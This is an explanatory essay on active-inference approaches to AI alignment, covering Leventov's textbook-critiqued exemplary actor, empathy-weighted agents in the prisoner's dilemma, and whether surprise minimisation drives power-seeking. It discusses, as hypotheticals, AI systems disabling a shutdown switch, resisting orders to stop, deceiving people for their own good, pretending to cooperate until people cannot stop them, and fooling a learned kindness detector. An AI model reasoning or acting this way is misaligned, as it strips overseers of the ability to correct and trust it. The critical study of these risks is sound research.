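In May 2023 Leventov tried to turn the idea into a design. He started from an architecture that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed in 2022. Meta's *I-JEPA* (2023) describes LeCun's aim as machines that learn an internal model of how the world works, so that they can learn faster, plan complex tasks and adapt to unfamiliar situations. LeCun's full design, the Hierarchical Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (H-JEPA), predicts abstract summaries of what will happen, at several time scales, instead of every pixel. A cost module rates the predicted states, and the agent looks for plans with a low cost. Some of the costs are fixed in advance and others come from training.

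Steven Byrnes, who later questioned the Gaia Network, argued that LeCun's plan left the alignment problem unsolved. In one of his scenarios, people train part of the AI's cost module on examples of kind behaviour. The AI notices that it likes watching films of happy people and starts editing its own. It then discovers that certain textures make a film extraordinarily pleasing, because they fool the part of the system that is supposed to detect kindness.

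Leventov answered in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* that the AI in this story has a bad epistemology. He suggested adding a separate critic for each discipline, to judge whether a plan showed good ethics, mathematics, physics, game theory and so on. He thought the biggest problem might be that humans don't agree on these disciplines, and he doubted that a neural network could learn an abstract discipline from labelled examples.

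Byrnes set aside the biggest problem by assuming that only one person, Alice, matters and that she has firm views on what it means for a plan to respect physics or game theory. Even then, he had no idea, "not even vaguely", what code to write.

Three weeks later, Leventov replied at length in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*. His reply relies on what he calls an exemplary actor, a program built around a large language model that writes plans for other systems to imitate. The language model, which he imagined as about the level of a future GPT-5 or GPT-6, has tools for calculation, a database of facts, and a set of approved textbooks on subjects such as epistemology, rationality, ethics and physics. It works in a loop:

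1. The program receives a written description of a situation.
2. The language model drafts a plan and explains why it is the best one.
3. The program loads one textbook and asks the model to criticise the plan from that book's point of view.
4. The program discards the criticism if it is trivial or forced. Otherwise the model revises the plan and its explanation.
5. The program goes on to the next textbook, and keeps going through the whole set until no book prompts a further change.

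This is much more concrete than a critic for each discipline, and Byrnes's Alice could now choose the books. But the textbooks would be hard to obtain. Leventov wanted them to fit together so tightly that nobody could change one theory without disturbing the others. He conceded that no satisfactory scientific theories of ethics or consciousness exist yet, and expected scientists at the leading AI companies to develop them with help from the same powerful language model. The model would therefore help write the standard later used to judge its plans.

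In the cake example, the exemplary actor's decision depends heavily on the ethics textbook. The physics textbook doesn't cover who should have the cake, and the game theory textbook may recommend the coin toss. Under an ethics textbook that told the reader to maximise welfare, the cake would go to the hungrier agent, while under one based on property rights it would go to whoever baked it. Whoever approves the ethics textbook therefore brings in the preferences that the argument from shared models left out. Leventov would resist this description because he regards ethical conduct as a feature of how an agent behaves and not as a goal, but the choice of textbook would still determine who gets the cake.

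Leventov sees a darker possibility in the same place. A scientific theory of ethics might conclude that it would be better to replace humans with some other conscious form of life. An AI that followed such a theory would be perfectly aligned with its textbooks. He also lists risks that don't depend on the choice of books:

- The language model needs to be able to think through an enemy's plans in order to defend against them, so anyone who stole it could ask it to design a weapon.
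- The model may reason in ways too densely connected for people to follow, in which case its textbook-style explanations would not reflect how it reached the plan.
- Criticism in ordinary language may not be enough to make a plan really conform to a theory.
- A strictly ethical AI might refuse to act in markets or international conflicts where it saw no acceptable way to win, which would put it at a disadvantage against others with fewer scruples.

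### Training a second agent on the first

The exemplary actor would be slow, perhaps taking tens of minutes per plan, and its information about the world would come only from text. Leventov therefore proposed using its plans to train an agent of LeCun's type, which learns directly from its sensors.

The training method is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which teaches a neural network to produce a variety of good answers, each with a probability in proportion to how good it is. Here the answers are plans. The agent stores a plan as a chain of abstract states and actions, and the exemplary actor's written plan serves as a description of that hidden chain. Leventov's agent would learn four skills:

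- to build a plan that leads from the present state to a target state;
- to work out the plan behind a written description, which would also help it understand other people's intentions;
- to explain its own plan in words;
- to undo steps in a plan, so that it could go back and improve it.

The exemplary actor could invent as many training situations as needed. Because the agent would learn to favour plans like the exemplary actor's, Leventov dropped LeCun's cost module. LeCun had proposed adding together the agent's moral costs and the costs to the agent itself. If the agent's own destruction has an infinite cost, no moral consideration can outweigh it, so the agent could never sacrifice itself to save anyone. Leventov hoped that learning from reasoned examples would avoid this.

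Leventov estimated that training the second agent might cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model, which he put at about a billion dollars, and might not be feasible until five to ten years after the exemplary actor existed. No part of the design has a working prototype, and Leventov wrote that he didn't expect anyone to implement it. He wanted alignment researchers to practise finding faults in such proposals so that they would be ready when AI systems began to write them.

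A reader soon raised the main objection, asking why anyone who already had an aligned system built on a language model would use it to train an H-JEPA agent that is harder to interpret. Leventov disputed that the agent would be harder to interpret, but agreed that there was "not much reason" to train it. When he began writing, he had expected the agent to have some significant advantage.

The reader had expected Leventov to say speed. Leventov doubted that speed mattered, because he thought an AI that took ten minutes to decide would be about as powerful in the world as one that took a second. The reader answered that a faster agent can consider more plans in the same time and would probably be cheaper to run. Leventov then strengthened the case against his own design. He said the exemplary actor can be updated by replacing a textbook, but an agent trained on its plans stays tied to the old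 edition, and the textbooks might be out of date before the very expensive training finished.

So the discussion made the H-JEPA half look unnecessary without undermining the exemplary actor. But the exemplary actor most needed scrutiny, because nothing else in the proposal works unless that actor is already aligned. Leventov (2023) had posted it separately on 29 May because he thought it deserved its own discussion, but that post drew no comments on the Alignment Forum.

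Researchers have continued to work on LeCun's architecture without the alignment scheme. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) applies the architecture's style of training to language models, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of system that Leventov wanted to connect.

### Alignment as translation

In February 2024 Leventov returned to the question in *AI alignment as a translation problem*, this time with agents that differ from the start. Two learners, human or artificial, have made different measurements of some system and have different interests in how to manage it, such as a farmer and an AI responsible for the same river. They can agree on a plan only if each considers it beneficial. Leventov infers that they need to find a shared model that extends both of their own, at least for the river, their interests in it and the means of controlling it.

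He argues from Gödel's theorems in logic that no agent can fully know how it generalises from what it has learned, so neither can simply hand over its way of thinking. They can only exchange symbols, learn from them, and check whether they can now think of a plan that both expect will do more good than harm. They can then act on a low-risk plan, make new observations and talk again.

This leads Leventov to think that two popular ways of describing the problem largely misconceive it, apart from their role in preventing deception and keeping a balance of power. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The other is weak-to-strong generalisation, the hope that a strong AI will learn the right lesson from a weaker supervisor's imperfect instructions. Leventov expects AI systems to perceive far more than people do about most things,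 so he thinks most of the learning will have to go from AI to people.

He therefore prefers research that tries to recover an AI's own concepts over research that looks inside it for human ones. He would also like AI systems to generalise as people do, and recommends giving them what Bengio calls the consciousness prior, a tendency to think with a few variables at a time, as people do when they put a thought into a sentence. Such systems would explain data with small causal models that people could read and other systems could combine. He hopes companies will adopt this approach because it would be profitable.

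The translation post avoids the mistake of the 2023 argument by recognizing that interests differ. In its cake example, A and B talk and discover that a coin toss is better for both of them than a struggle. But Leventov sets aside bargaining power and deception, and assumes that the agents have to respect each other's interests. If A can take the cake without a struggle, A does best by taking it and gains nothing from the conversation. The hard part of aligning a very capable AI is getting it to respect our interests when it doesn't have to.

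Others on the forum had used the same metaphor. *Alignment as Translation*, an earlier LessWrong post, treats the central problem as translating accurately between the concepts people use and the possibly very alien ones an AI uses. According to a summary of the post, each proposed method only reduces the amount of translation needed, and none explains how to do the first translation. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* distinguishes two problems. One is conveying human goals to an AI that understands them less well than people do, which its author expects ordinary progress in AI mostly to solve. The other, which is harder, is translating those goals into concepts beyond human understanding. Leventov's emphasis on people learning from AI concerns this harder problem.

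Outside the forums, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024) that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. This is a more modest claim than Leventov's from 2023, because a necessary condition may be far from sufficient. Two agents who want the same cake can use a shared language to agree on a coin toss, but one can also use it to tell the other that the cake is already gone.

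The published discussion of Leventov's translation post concerned a side issue, his citation of the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that translation is never fully determinate. A commenter asked how the argument led to Leventov's next step, since it seemed to make no difference to how anyone behaves. Leventov agreed that it had no tangible bearing on alignment, beyond confirming that nobody can be completely certain an AI is safe, and deleted the paragraph.

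## Can an active inference agent be designed to care about others?

In the cake example, A can understand B perfectly and still take the cake, because A's preferences take no account of B's hunger. Two papers address this. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, describe how an agent could learn what other people want and then act to spare them harm. The paper, which Friston co-wrote, is a research roadmap with no experiments of its own. Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built simple agents that count part of a partner's gains and losses as their own, and had them play a repeated game.

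### Learning what the world contains

The designer of the machine in the hot room gave it a model in which the room was either hot or not, and the room's state caused the sensor's readings. Da Costa and colleagues want agents that learn for themselves which hidden things exist and what causes what, a problem they call structure learning. An agent that deals with people needs this ability because no designer can write down a model of everyone it will meet.

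Suppose the sensor often reads "hot" around dinner time, and the agent considers adding an oven to its model. Suppose the oven would raise accuracy from −12 to −7 nats and complexity from 2 to 4 nats. The log evidence, which is accuracy minus complexity, would then rise from −14 to −11. If the agent initially thought the two models were equally likely, it should now think the model with the oven is about 20 times as probable as the one without it.

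The agent would revise its structure less often than its beliefs or parameters, and only after a larger batch of observations. It would check even less often whether a simpler model would have done as well.

The difficulty is the number of possible structures, since ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ different causal networks. Da Costa and colleagues would narrow the search by giving the agent core knowledge, assumptions that hold in any world it could find itself in. Human infants similarly seem to be born with some grasp of objects, places and other minds. For example, objects can't affect one another at a distance but agents can, so if two things seem to interact from opposite sides of a room, at least one must be an agent. Da Costa and colleagues would also treat models that express the same information as one model, and build all models from a few standard parts that people can read.

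They cite AXIOM, the model VERSES AI later licensed to Prodigii, as evidence that parts of the plan work. AXIOM mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. This is evidence that such an agent can learn about objects, but learning about a person's wishes is a different task. They say the ability to represent agents whose models differ from one's own "remains to be developed".

### From a person's choices to their wishes

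A person's generative model includes her preferences, so an agent that learned the model would learn them too. Da Costa and colleagues propose that the agent watch what a person sees and does, assume that she chooses plans with low expected free energy, and look for the model that best explains her choices. Researchers in computational psychiatry already do something similar when they compare several models of a patient's decisions and keep the best one. An agent could also take a shortcut and assume that the person's model is the same as its own, but that would be a poor assumption for an AI teaching a child.

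Such an agent would have a reason to ask questions, since uncertainty about a person raises the expected free energy of its plans. An assistant unsure what a user meant would ask before acting, without needing a separate rule for this.

The agent then needs a measure of how well the person is doing. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log evidence for their generative model given what they experience, and harm as its negative. Harm is therefore surprise, measured in nats. If someone's model gives a cool room a probability of 0.9 and a hot one 0.1, they suffer 0.11 nats of harm in a cool room and 2.3 in a hot one.

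This fits everyday ideas of harm badly. A prisoner who has come to expect every day in his cell feels little surprise, while a woman who unexpectedly inherits a fortune feels a great deal. A defender could reply that a person's model describes how things *should* go from that person's point of view, so the cell still conflicts with the prisoner's wish to be free. But this reply requires separating what people expect from what they want, and Da Costa and colleagues write that in active inference "expectations are preferences". Millidge and colleagues had already noted that an agent can confuse the two in its own model, and here it could make the same mistake about the person it should protect.

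They define alignment in the same terms. An agent is aligned with you if it behaves the way things should under your model. They recognize that this definition is too weak, because a motionless rock does exactly what you expect without helping you.

### Asimov's First Law as a formula

To get from predictable to helpful behaviour, Da Costa and colleagues borrow the Three Laws of Robotics from Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. Da Costa and colleagues note that Asimov used the laws to show how simple rules can fail, and they don't offer them as a solution.

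Their version of the First Law describes an agent whose only preferences concern another person's harm, h. It scores each action a by

G(a) = KL( P(h | a) ‖ P(h) ) + E[ −ln P(o | h) ]

where P(h | a) is the harm the agent predicts if it takes the action and P(h) is the harm it prefers. They suggest a preference that falls off exponentially, so that little or no harm is far more welcome than a lot. The two terms are the usual risk and ambiguity, applied only to the person's harm, and o stands for what the agent observes.

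In an invented example, a home-care robot sees an old man reach for a bottle of pills and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is the wrong one. The robot's preferences give serious harm a probability of 0.05. If it takes the bottle away and the bottle was the right one, the man goes without medicine he needs. If it first asks him which pills he wants, it expects the chance of serious harm to fall to 0.05, and it would be able to tell how he is doing 95 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

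| Action | Chance of serious harm | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Take the bottle away | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Ask him first | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The robot asks. The formula scores doing nothing like any other action, so it covers harm through inaction. The robot becomes more cautious as its preferences become stricter. If its preferences gave serious harm a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05, the risk of doing nothing would rise from 0.32 to 1.46.

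The formula has the same quirk that made the machine in the hot room prefer the window to the air conditioner. If the robot could make harm impossible, that plan's risk would be ln(1 / 0.95), or about 0.05, slightly worse than the zero risk of a plan that leaves a 5 per cent chance of harm. A stricter preference makes the effect smaller, but any preference that gives harm some probability has it, including the exponential one.

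### Obedience as something the robot learns

Da Costa and colleagues let the agent develop further preferences from experience, and they expect it to discover the other two laws without being given them, because both serve the First. People are surprised when their orders are ignored, and surprise counts as harm, so the robot would learn to obey. It might also learn to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

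On this account the robot obeys only as a means to the person's well-being. Da Costa and colleagues accept that it would do whatever makes people better off, even without their knowledge or against their explicit orders. They therefore want to limit its power to intervene until it has a superhuman understanding of what is good for people. But people can't easily check a judgement that is better than their own, so it is unclear how anyone would know when to lift the limit. The robot might also have reason to refuse an order to shut down if it expected people to come to more harm without it.

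They propose several refinements. In the original design, the robot looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does. If it were caring for a child who thinks no further than bedtime, it would ignore the effects of a bad diet over ten years. They expect this to matter less when a robot looks after several people, because it would use the longest planning horizon in the group. They also suggest counting the well-being of every organism in the robot's surroundings, not only of humans.

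The largest change would not require agents to model other minds. Gut bacteria, for example, mostly get along with their host, presumably without modelling what it wants. Da Costa and colleagues propose studying free-energy equilibria, in which every member of a group does as well as it can by its own model. This extends the Nash equilibrium of game theory, where no player gains by changing only its own choice, to agents with limited powers of reasoning. The researchers cite simulations in which populations reach such equilibria once all members share a model and its preferences, perhaps over evolutionary time. But sharing preferences is most of what alignment has to achieve. The game that Albarracin and colleagues used also shows that an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

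### A game with an adjustable amount of concern

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Two selfish players therefore end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

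Albarracin and colleagues changed what the players care about. Each agent scores an action by

G(social) = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

where λ, the empathy parameter, runs from 0 (the agent counts only its own results) to 1 (it counts only its partner's). The agent sees the outcome of every round exactly, so G is simply its expected points with the sign reversed. It also gets a small bonus for actions that would tell it more about its partner.

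An agent with λ above 0.4 should cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. If it expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 points at any λ and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2.

In the abstract, the researchers describe one model that the agent reconfigures between its own viewpoint and its partner's. In the program, each agent has two models of the same form, one to follow the game and one to predict its partner. It computes both scores at once and blends them. The agent estimates how inclined its partner is to cooperate, how strongly the partner responds to past moves, how consistent the partner is, and how much the partner cares about the agent. It keeps many guesses about these traits and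 gives more weight to those that predicted the partner's last move. When it has little evidence, it relies more on a default prediction.

The agent doesn't have to find out what its partner wants, because the researchers gave it the table of points. So the simulations don't test this step, which Da Costa and colleagues find hardest.

### What happened in the simulations

In one experiment, both agents had the same λ and played 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each value. They recorded how often both agents cooperated:

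| λ of both agents | Learning about the partner | Not learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Cooperation rises steeply near the calculated threshold, though the exact figures are less certain. Albarracin and colleagues put the steepest change at a λ of about 0.24 in the first version of their paper, from February 2026, and at 0.45 in a revision that August. They found that learning about a partner made cooperation slightly rarer in the first version and slightly more common in the revision. How the agents predict one another clearly affects the threshold, but in both versions agents with little concern for their partners rarely cooperated.

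A second experiment separated understanding a partner from caring about it. It compared selfish agents (λ = 0), selfish agents that also learned to predict their partner, and empathic agents (λ = 0.6) that learned the same way. Pairs of selfish agents never both cooperated, and adding prediction didn't change that. Pairs of empathic agents both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. This agrees with the ring simulation, and the comparison is cleaner because it changes one thing at a time.

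The result is nearly built in, though. An agent with a λ of 0.6 cooperates because cooperating earns it a better score, so the experiment mostly confirms that the program follows the formula. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's results should behave the same way. In their view, active inference contributes a common unit for weighing an agent's own gains, its partner's gains and the value of information against one another.

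Concern also made agents easy to exploit. When an empathic agent met a selfish one, it kept cooperating and finished an average of 4.99 points behind per round, out of a possible 5. In another test, the partner always defected. The empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. With a λ of 0.6, giving the partner 5 points is worth 3 to the agent and defecting is worth only 1, so cooperating was the better choice by the agent's own standards.

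Whether this is a defect depends on the partner. Most people would be content with an AI that served its owner and asked for nothing back, but less so if another AI or a fraudster could make it hand over everything it had.

Planning further ahead didn't make the agents more cooperative in general. At a λ of 0.4, the pair cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds when one agent looked three moves ahead, compared with 53 per cent when it looked only one move ahead. But planning further ahead helped when cooperating now would bring cooperation later. Against tit-for-tat, a player that copies the other's last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 95 per cent of the time when it looked two moves ahead, up from 47 per cent.

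The researchers also gave some agents a negative weight on their partner's points, so that they gained from its losses. Pairs of these spiteful agents both defected in every round, and pairs of merely selfish agents did so in 99.9 per cent of rounds, so an observer couldn't tell malice from indifference by watching them play. This makes it hard to judge an AI's motives by its behaviour in a few test situations.

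### Getting people wrong

Neither design prevents the agent from misjudging what people want. A man who reaches for the sleeping pills may want to sleep, or he may have misread the label and want an aspirin. An agent that sees only the choice can't tell which, and it will harm him if it wrongly assumes that he read the label correctly. Da Costa and colleagues warn that several structures can fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and they want agents to consider more than one. Asking questions also helps, provided the agent trusts the answers.

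Suppose the home-care robot wrongly becomes 90 per cent sure that the man has the wrong bottle, and also decides that he is too confused for a question to help. Asking him scores 2.6 and taking the bottle away 0.6, so it takes the bottle, whatever he says. The formula is as cautious as before, but the caution now harms him. In Albarracin and colleagues' agents, a higher λ would make this kind of error worse by giving more weight to the agent's mistaken picture of its partner.

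### More than one person

When an agent's actions affect several people, its designer has to decide how much harm to one person is acceptable for the sake of others. Da Costa and colleagues suggest using the same preferred distribution over harm for each person and treating each person independently. They leave the choice of distribution open, as an ethical and social question beyond the scope of their paper.

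The mathematical form of the agent's preference against harm determines whether it matters how harm is divided among people. Suppose one plan leaves Ann with 4 nats of harm and Ben with none, and another leaves each of them with 2. If the preference falls off exponentially as harm increases, every nat counts equally and the two plans score the same. If it falls off like half of a bell curve, the penalty grows with the square of the harm, and the plan that spreads the harm scores clearly better.

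Albarracin and colleagues propose an extension to larger groups but haven't tested it. The agent keeps a weight of 1 − λ on itself and divides λ equally among the others. If λ is 0.6, a single partner gets a weight of 0.6, but each of a thousand others gets 0.0006, while the agent still gives itself 0.4. It would therefore let any one of them lose over 600 points to gain one point for itself. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that a group version would raise questions of fairness and of in-groups and out-groups.

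### An agent much more capable than the people it models

If harm is surprise under a person's own model, an agent can reduce it by improving her life, but also by making her days uniform or persuading her to expect less. A more capable agent would find more ways to reduce it. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent might choose to deceive or manipulate people for their own good, which they compare to telling white lies. What they call empathy is the ability to form beliefs about another's mental state. This ability doesn't make an agent benevolent, and they acknowledge that an agent with other aims could use it against people.

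Albarracin and colleagues agree, and their selfish agents show the risk on a small scale. To protect empathic agents from exploitation, they would let λ change, so that an agent cares less about partners who don't return its concern. This may be sensible between two AI systems, but it could be dangerous between an AI and people, because some people, such as infants and the very ill, can't reciprocate. The AI might also see somebody who wanted to switch it off as a defector, and so care less about that person when it mattered most.

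### From four outcomes to large neural networks

Albarracin and colleagues' agents act in a world with only four possible states and two actions, but the number of plans doubles with every step an agent looks ahead, reaching about a billion at thirty steps. They suggest standard ways to reduce the search. They also say the framework needs testing in richer settings, first in simulated worlds where agents gather resources and choose their partners, then in tasks that require communication, and then in continuous environments. Cooperative games with people would test whether the framework improves trust.

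This is harder to do in the most capable AI systems, which are large neural networks with no parameter λ for a designer to set. Some researchers hope to find or train something equivalent. In a master's thesis, Wyrick (2025) reports that artificial neural networks of suitable size, with some coupling between how they represent themselves and others, develop shared representations similar to mirror neurons. These are brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Wyrick found that these circuits support cooperative behaviour and suggests building such mechanisms into AI alongside existing alignment methods. However, a network could represent others in the same terms as itself and still give their welfare no weight.

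### Can an agent with nothing at stake cooperate?

The full title of David Manheim's post *Grounded Ghosts in the Machine*, published on 10 April 2025, also includes mirror neurons, along with "Friston blankets", meaning the Markov blankets of the free energy principle. In the summary on his newsletter, *Exploring Cooperation*, Manheim asks whether anyone can truly cooperate with an agent that has no stakes in the outcome, and suggests that current AI systems might be faking cooperation.

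The simulations suggest that stakes aren't necessary for cooperation, if cooperation means only behaviour. When Albarracin and colleagues had agents give their own points a negative weight and their partner's a positive one, pairs of these agents cooperated in every round. But the agents cooperated because somebody fixed their weights, and the researchers say that their model can show the effects of concern for others but can't explain its origin. They cite work arguing that stable care depends on an agent having needs of its own, which is close to Manheim's worry. But an AI with such needs would have something to protect from the people who run it.

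LessWrong user Davidmanheim also posted the piece there, where it had 9 points and no comments in October 2025. A related post from July 2025, arguing that cooperative AI fails unless its words reliably refer to things in the world, had 22 points and no comments.

The two technical papers also seem to have drawn little discussion on the forums. A web search for the title of Albarracin and colleagues' paper finds no forum thread about it, though a post could discuss the work without naming it. It is unclear whether any of the forums discussed the paper by Da Costa and colleagues. A LessWrong post called *the ghost scale* independently connects empathy, alignment and active inference, in a theory that also covers art. Its author tested the theory in a simulation built with pymdp, an active inference software library that Albarracin and colleagues also used. The author reports that the theory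 "took a few honest beatings" during validation but that the results supported it overall.

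## Does minimising surprise make an AI safer or more power-seeking?

An active inference agent that receives an unexpected order to stop can reduce its surprise in two ways. It can accept the order and revise its expectations, or it can prevent anyone from stopping it. Writers who start from this theory have predicted both. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, argues that the drive to reduce surprise makes an agent responsive to correction. Leventov argued in July 2022 that active inference is a formal account of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources.

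### Beliefs written in English

Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, wants to keep the structure of active inference but replace most of its numbers with sentences. A model of a hot room needs three probabilities, but a model of a complicated environment needs large tables of them, which Wen considers no easier to read than the weights of a neural network. In Wen's design, a large language model writes and revises each agent's generative model in words. Wen illustrates this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. An agent would hold four kinds of statement:

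- what it should observe if a hypothesis is true, such as matching elements on both sides of a diagonal if the pattern is symmetrical;
- what its actions do, such as turning the pattern by 90 degrees without changing its structure;
- what it prefers, such as a simple solution that passes every test;
- what it assumes at the start, such as that most puzzles involve geometry.

The agent also estimates free energy in words. The language model reasons through two equivalent formulas and repeats this until its two conclusions agree. This should catch careless mistakes, but the same model writes both analyses, so a misconception in one will probably appear in the other.

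Many such agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Higher agents pass preferences down, and lower agents report prediction errors back up. A higher agent gives a firm command when it is confident in a preference and leaves more room for new evidence when it is less sure. Wen lists three safety benefits: an error stays with the agent that made it unless a higher agent lets it through, several agents can check an important decision, and lower agents inherit their values from above.

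Another part of the design works against that inheritance. If prediction errors persist, a high-level agent treats the system as stuck and creates new agents with different preferences. Wen would put unchangeable safety constraints in the prompts, but a language model still has to interpret them.

Wen argues briefly that active inference agents will respond to corrective feedback. These agents try to keep a stable, predictable model of the world and act to resolve unexpected observations, which Wen sees as a natural form of risk aversion. Wen doesn't derive the conclusion from the formulas, and an agent could equally resolve an unexpected observation by getting rid of whoever caused it.

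Wen also expects instrumental convergence. The agents may form coalitions, build reputations to bargain for resources, and protect themselves by accepting only gradual changes. Wen hopes to contain this by making agents state such goals in plain language and by keeping records that people can audit. Wen also wants researchers to watch for survival strategies among obsolete agents facing replacement.

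The paper describes itself as conceptual and tests none of this. It proposes adding three measurements to ARC: how well agents respond to human feedback in the middle of a task, how far they drift from their original constraints, and how humanlike their reasoning looks. The first two would bear directly on the safety claim. Solving the puzzles would now show little, since the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that a general-purpose model had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. Wen also acknowledges that reasoning in words may take too much computation, and that research on how language models work casts doubt on whether their sentences make them transparent.

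### Power as predictability

Leventov argued in 2022 that active inference agents protect themselves from surprises by predicting well and by moving to predictable environments that they prefer. The theory doesn't fix how far ahead they should plan. A person might plan a lifetime ahead, but an AI could plan indefinitely far ahead, and it could always improve its score by getting better at planning further ahead and carrying out its plans. Leventov therefore equated instrumental convergence with minimising expected free energy.

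He also worried that an AI might come to believe "I am an agent that minimises free energy", perhaps from reading the literature, and sometimes put that belief ahead of the preferences its makers had given it. He suggested letting the AI perceive the world only by talking to people. But it could then also act only through people, so influencing them would be its only way to make the world more predictable.

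Equating the two is too quick, because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with many different goals, and showing that each agent pursues its own goal efficiently doesn't establish it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives the kind of argument needed, but for reinforcement learning. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent could reach ten final outcomes, one of which is being switched off. If its favourite is picked at random, it has a reason to stay on nine times out of ten. The same reasoning should apply to randomly chosen prior preferences, but Leventov's post doesn't make that argument.

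Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, tried to make the idea measurable. He begins with a chess program that evaluates positions at random. It still plays better when it searches more deeply, because it tends to reach positions that offer many moves, and the best of many random values is usually higher than the best of a few. One roll of a twenty-sided die has a 5 per cent chance of giving a 20, while ten rolls have about a 40 per cent chance of giving at least one. Options are therefore valuable under uncertainty, but a player with a forced checkmate in eight moves has no further use for them.

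Hallgren then divides the variables that determine the game into those that one player, Alice, controls and those that her opponent, Bob, controls. If Bob has *n* yes-or-no choices in a position, the game can branch in 2ⁿ ways. Alice gains power as she reduces her uncertainty about what Bob will do, and she reaches the limit if she can read his mind. Hallgren calls this minimising the free energy of the environment.

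However, Alice could read Bob's mind and still be unable to change his move. Similarly, an AI that knows for certain that its operator will switch it off at noon has no uncertainty left, but it is about to lose all its power. Hallgren expected that better descriptions existed. He proposed an experiment to track how a chess-playing neural network's control over one square changes over time, but had not run it.

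Readers mostly responded to the general idea. One thought evolutionary theory was a more productive way to discuss it, and another asked for a derivation of free energy in a simple case. The longest exchange was about deception. A reader argued that agents do best by telling the truth when they meet repeatedly and can all gain. Hallgren replied that an AI planning far enough ahead would see the universe's energy as a fixed pool, so it might pretend to cooperate until people could no longer stop it.

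### A maze with a trap

In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), use empowerment, a measure that separates control from prediction. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe next. A predictable event such as an eclipse contributes nothing to an astronomer's empowerment, because the astronomer can't change it. The researchers computed empowerment for an agent in a small T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. Both arms are traps, so an agent that enters one will keep observing the same thing whatever it does. It can instead go down the stem first, where a cue shows which arm has the cheese.

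| Where the agent is | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 (the arms look alike) | 1 bit |
| In an arm | 1 | 0 bits |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.58 bits |

An active inference agent that plans only one step ahead visits the cue because doing so resolves one bit of uncertainty. The visit also gives it control, although nobody gave it control as a goal. Wilson and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy is enough to increase empowerment.

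The agent then goes to the cheese, where its empowerment is zero. It gained control in order to get the cheese it preferred, then gave up all of that control to reach it. It had no reason to keep control because nobody in this maze can take the cheese away. If other people could undo its results, it would have a reason. An agent that preferred seeing the same thing repeatedly would go straight into a trap, so even an agent's search for information depends on its preferences.

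On governance, the researchers also argue that physical limits are enough to control agents with no empowerment, but that highly empowered agents have to be controlled through their preferences. The simulation doesn't test this because its maze has no overseer.

### An order to stop

An invented example shows how preferences decide between the two readings. An AI is sorting parcels overnight when an operator orders it to shut down. If it complies, there is a 0.1 chance that the job gets finished anyway. If it disables the switch, the chance is 0.9. It has no preference about being switched on. It prefers finished jobs, and separately it prefers that people's instructions are followed. It can see both results directly, so a plan's score is its risk, the sum of the risks for the two preferences. Lower is better:

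| Preference for a finished job | Preference for followed instructions | Score for complying | Score for disabling the switch | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.53 | Complies |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 6.00 | 2.67 | Disables the switch |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.89 | 7.27 | Complies |

All three AIs had expected to finish, and they first update their beliefs to accept that the operator wants them to stop. Their model now matches what they observe, but the future they predict still differs from the one they prefer, and they can reduce that difference only by acting. Torresan and colleagues point out that designers have to specify preferences in advance, because active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do.

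Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, described the same mechanism in animals to Filan (2024) in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Evolution has fixed the expectation of a warm body, so if your body temperature drops, you act to correct the error, for example by putting on a jacket, instead of revising your model of yourself. Active inference researchers call such an expectation a fixed prior. In the second row, the expectation of a finished job is almost as rigid, and the operator stands in the way of finishing it.

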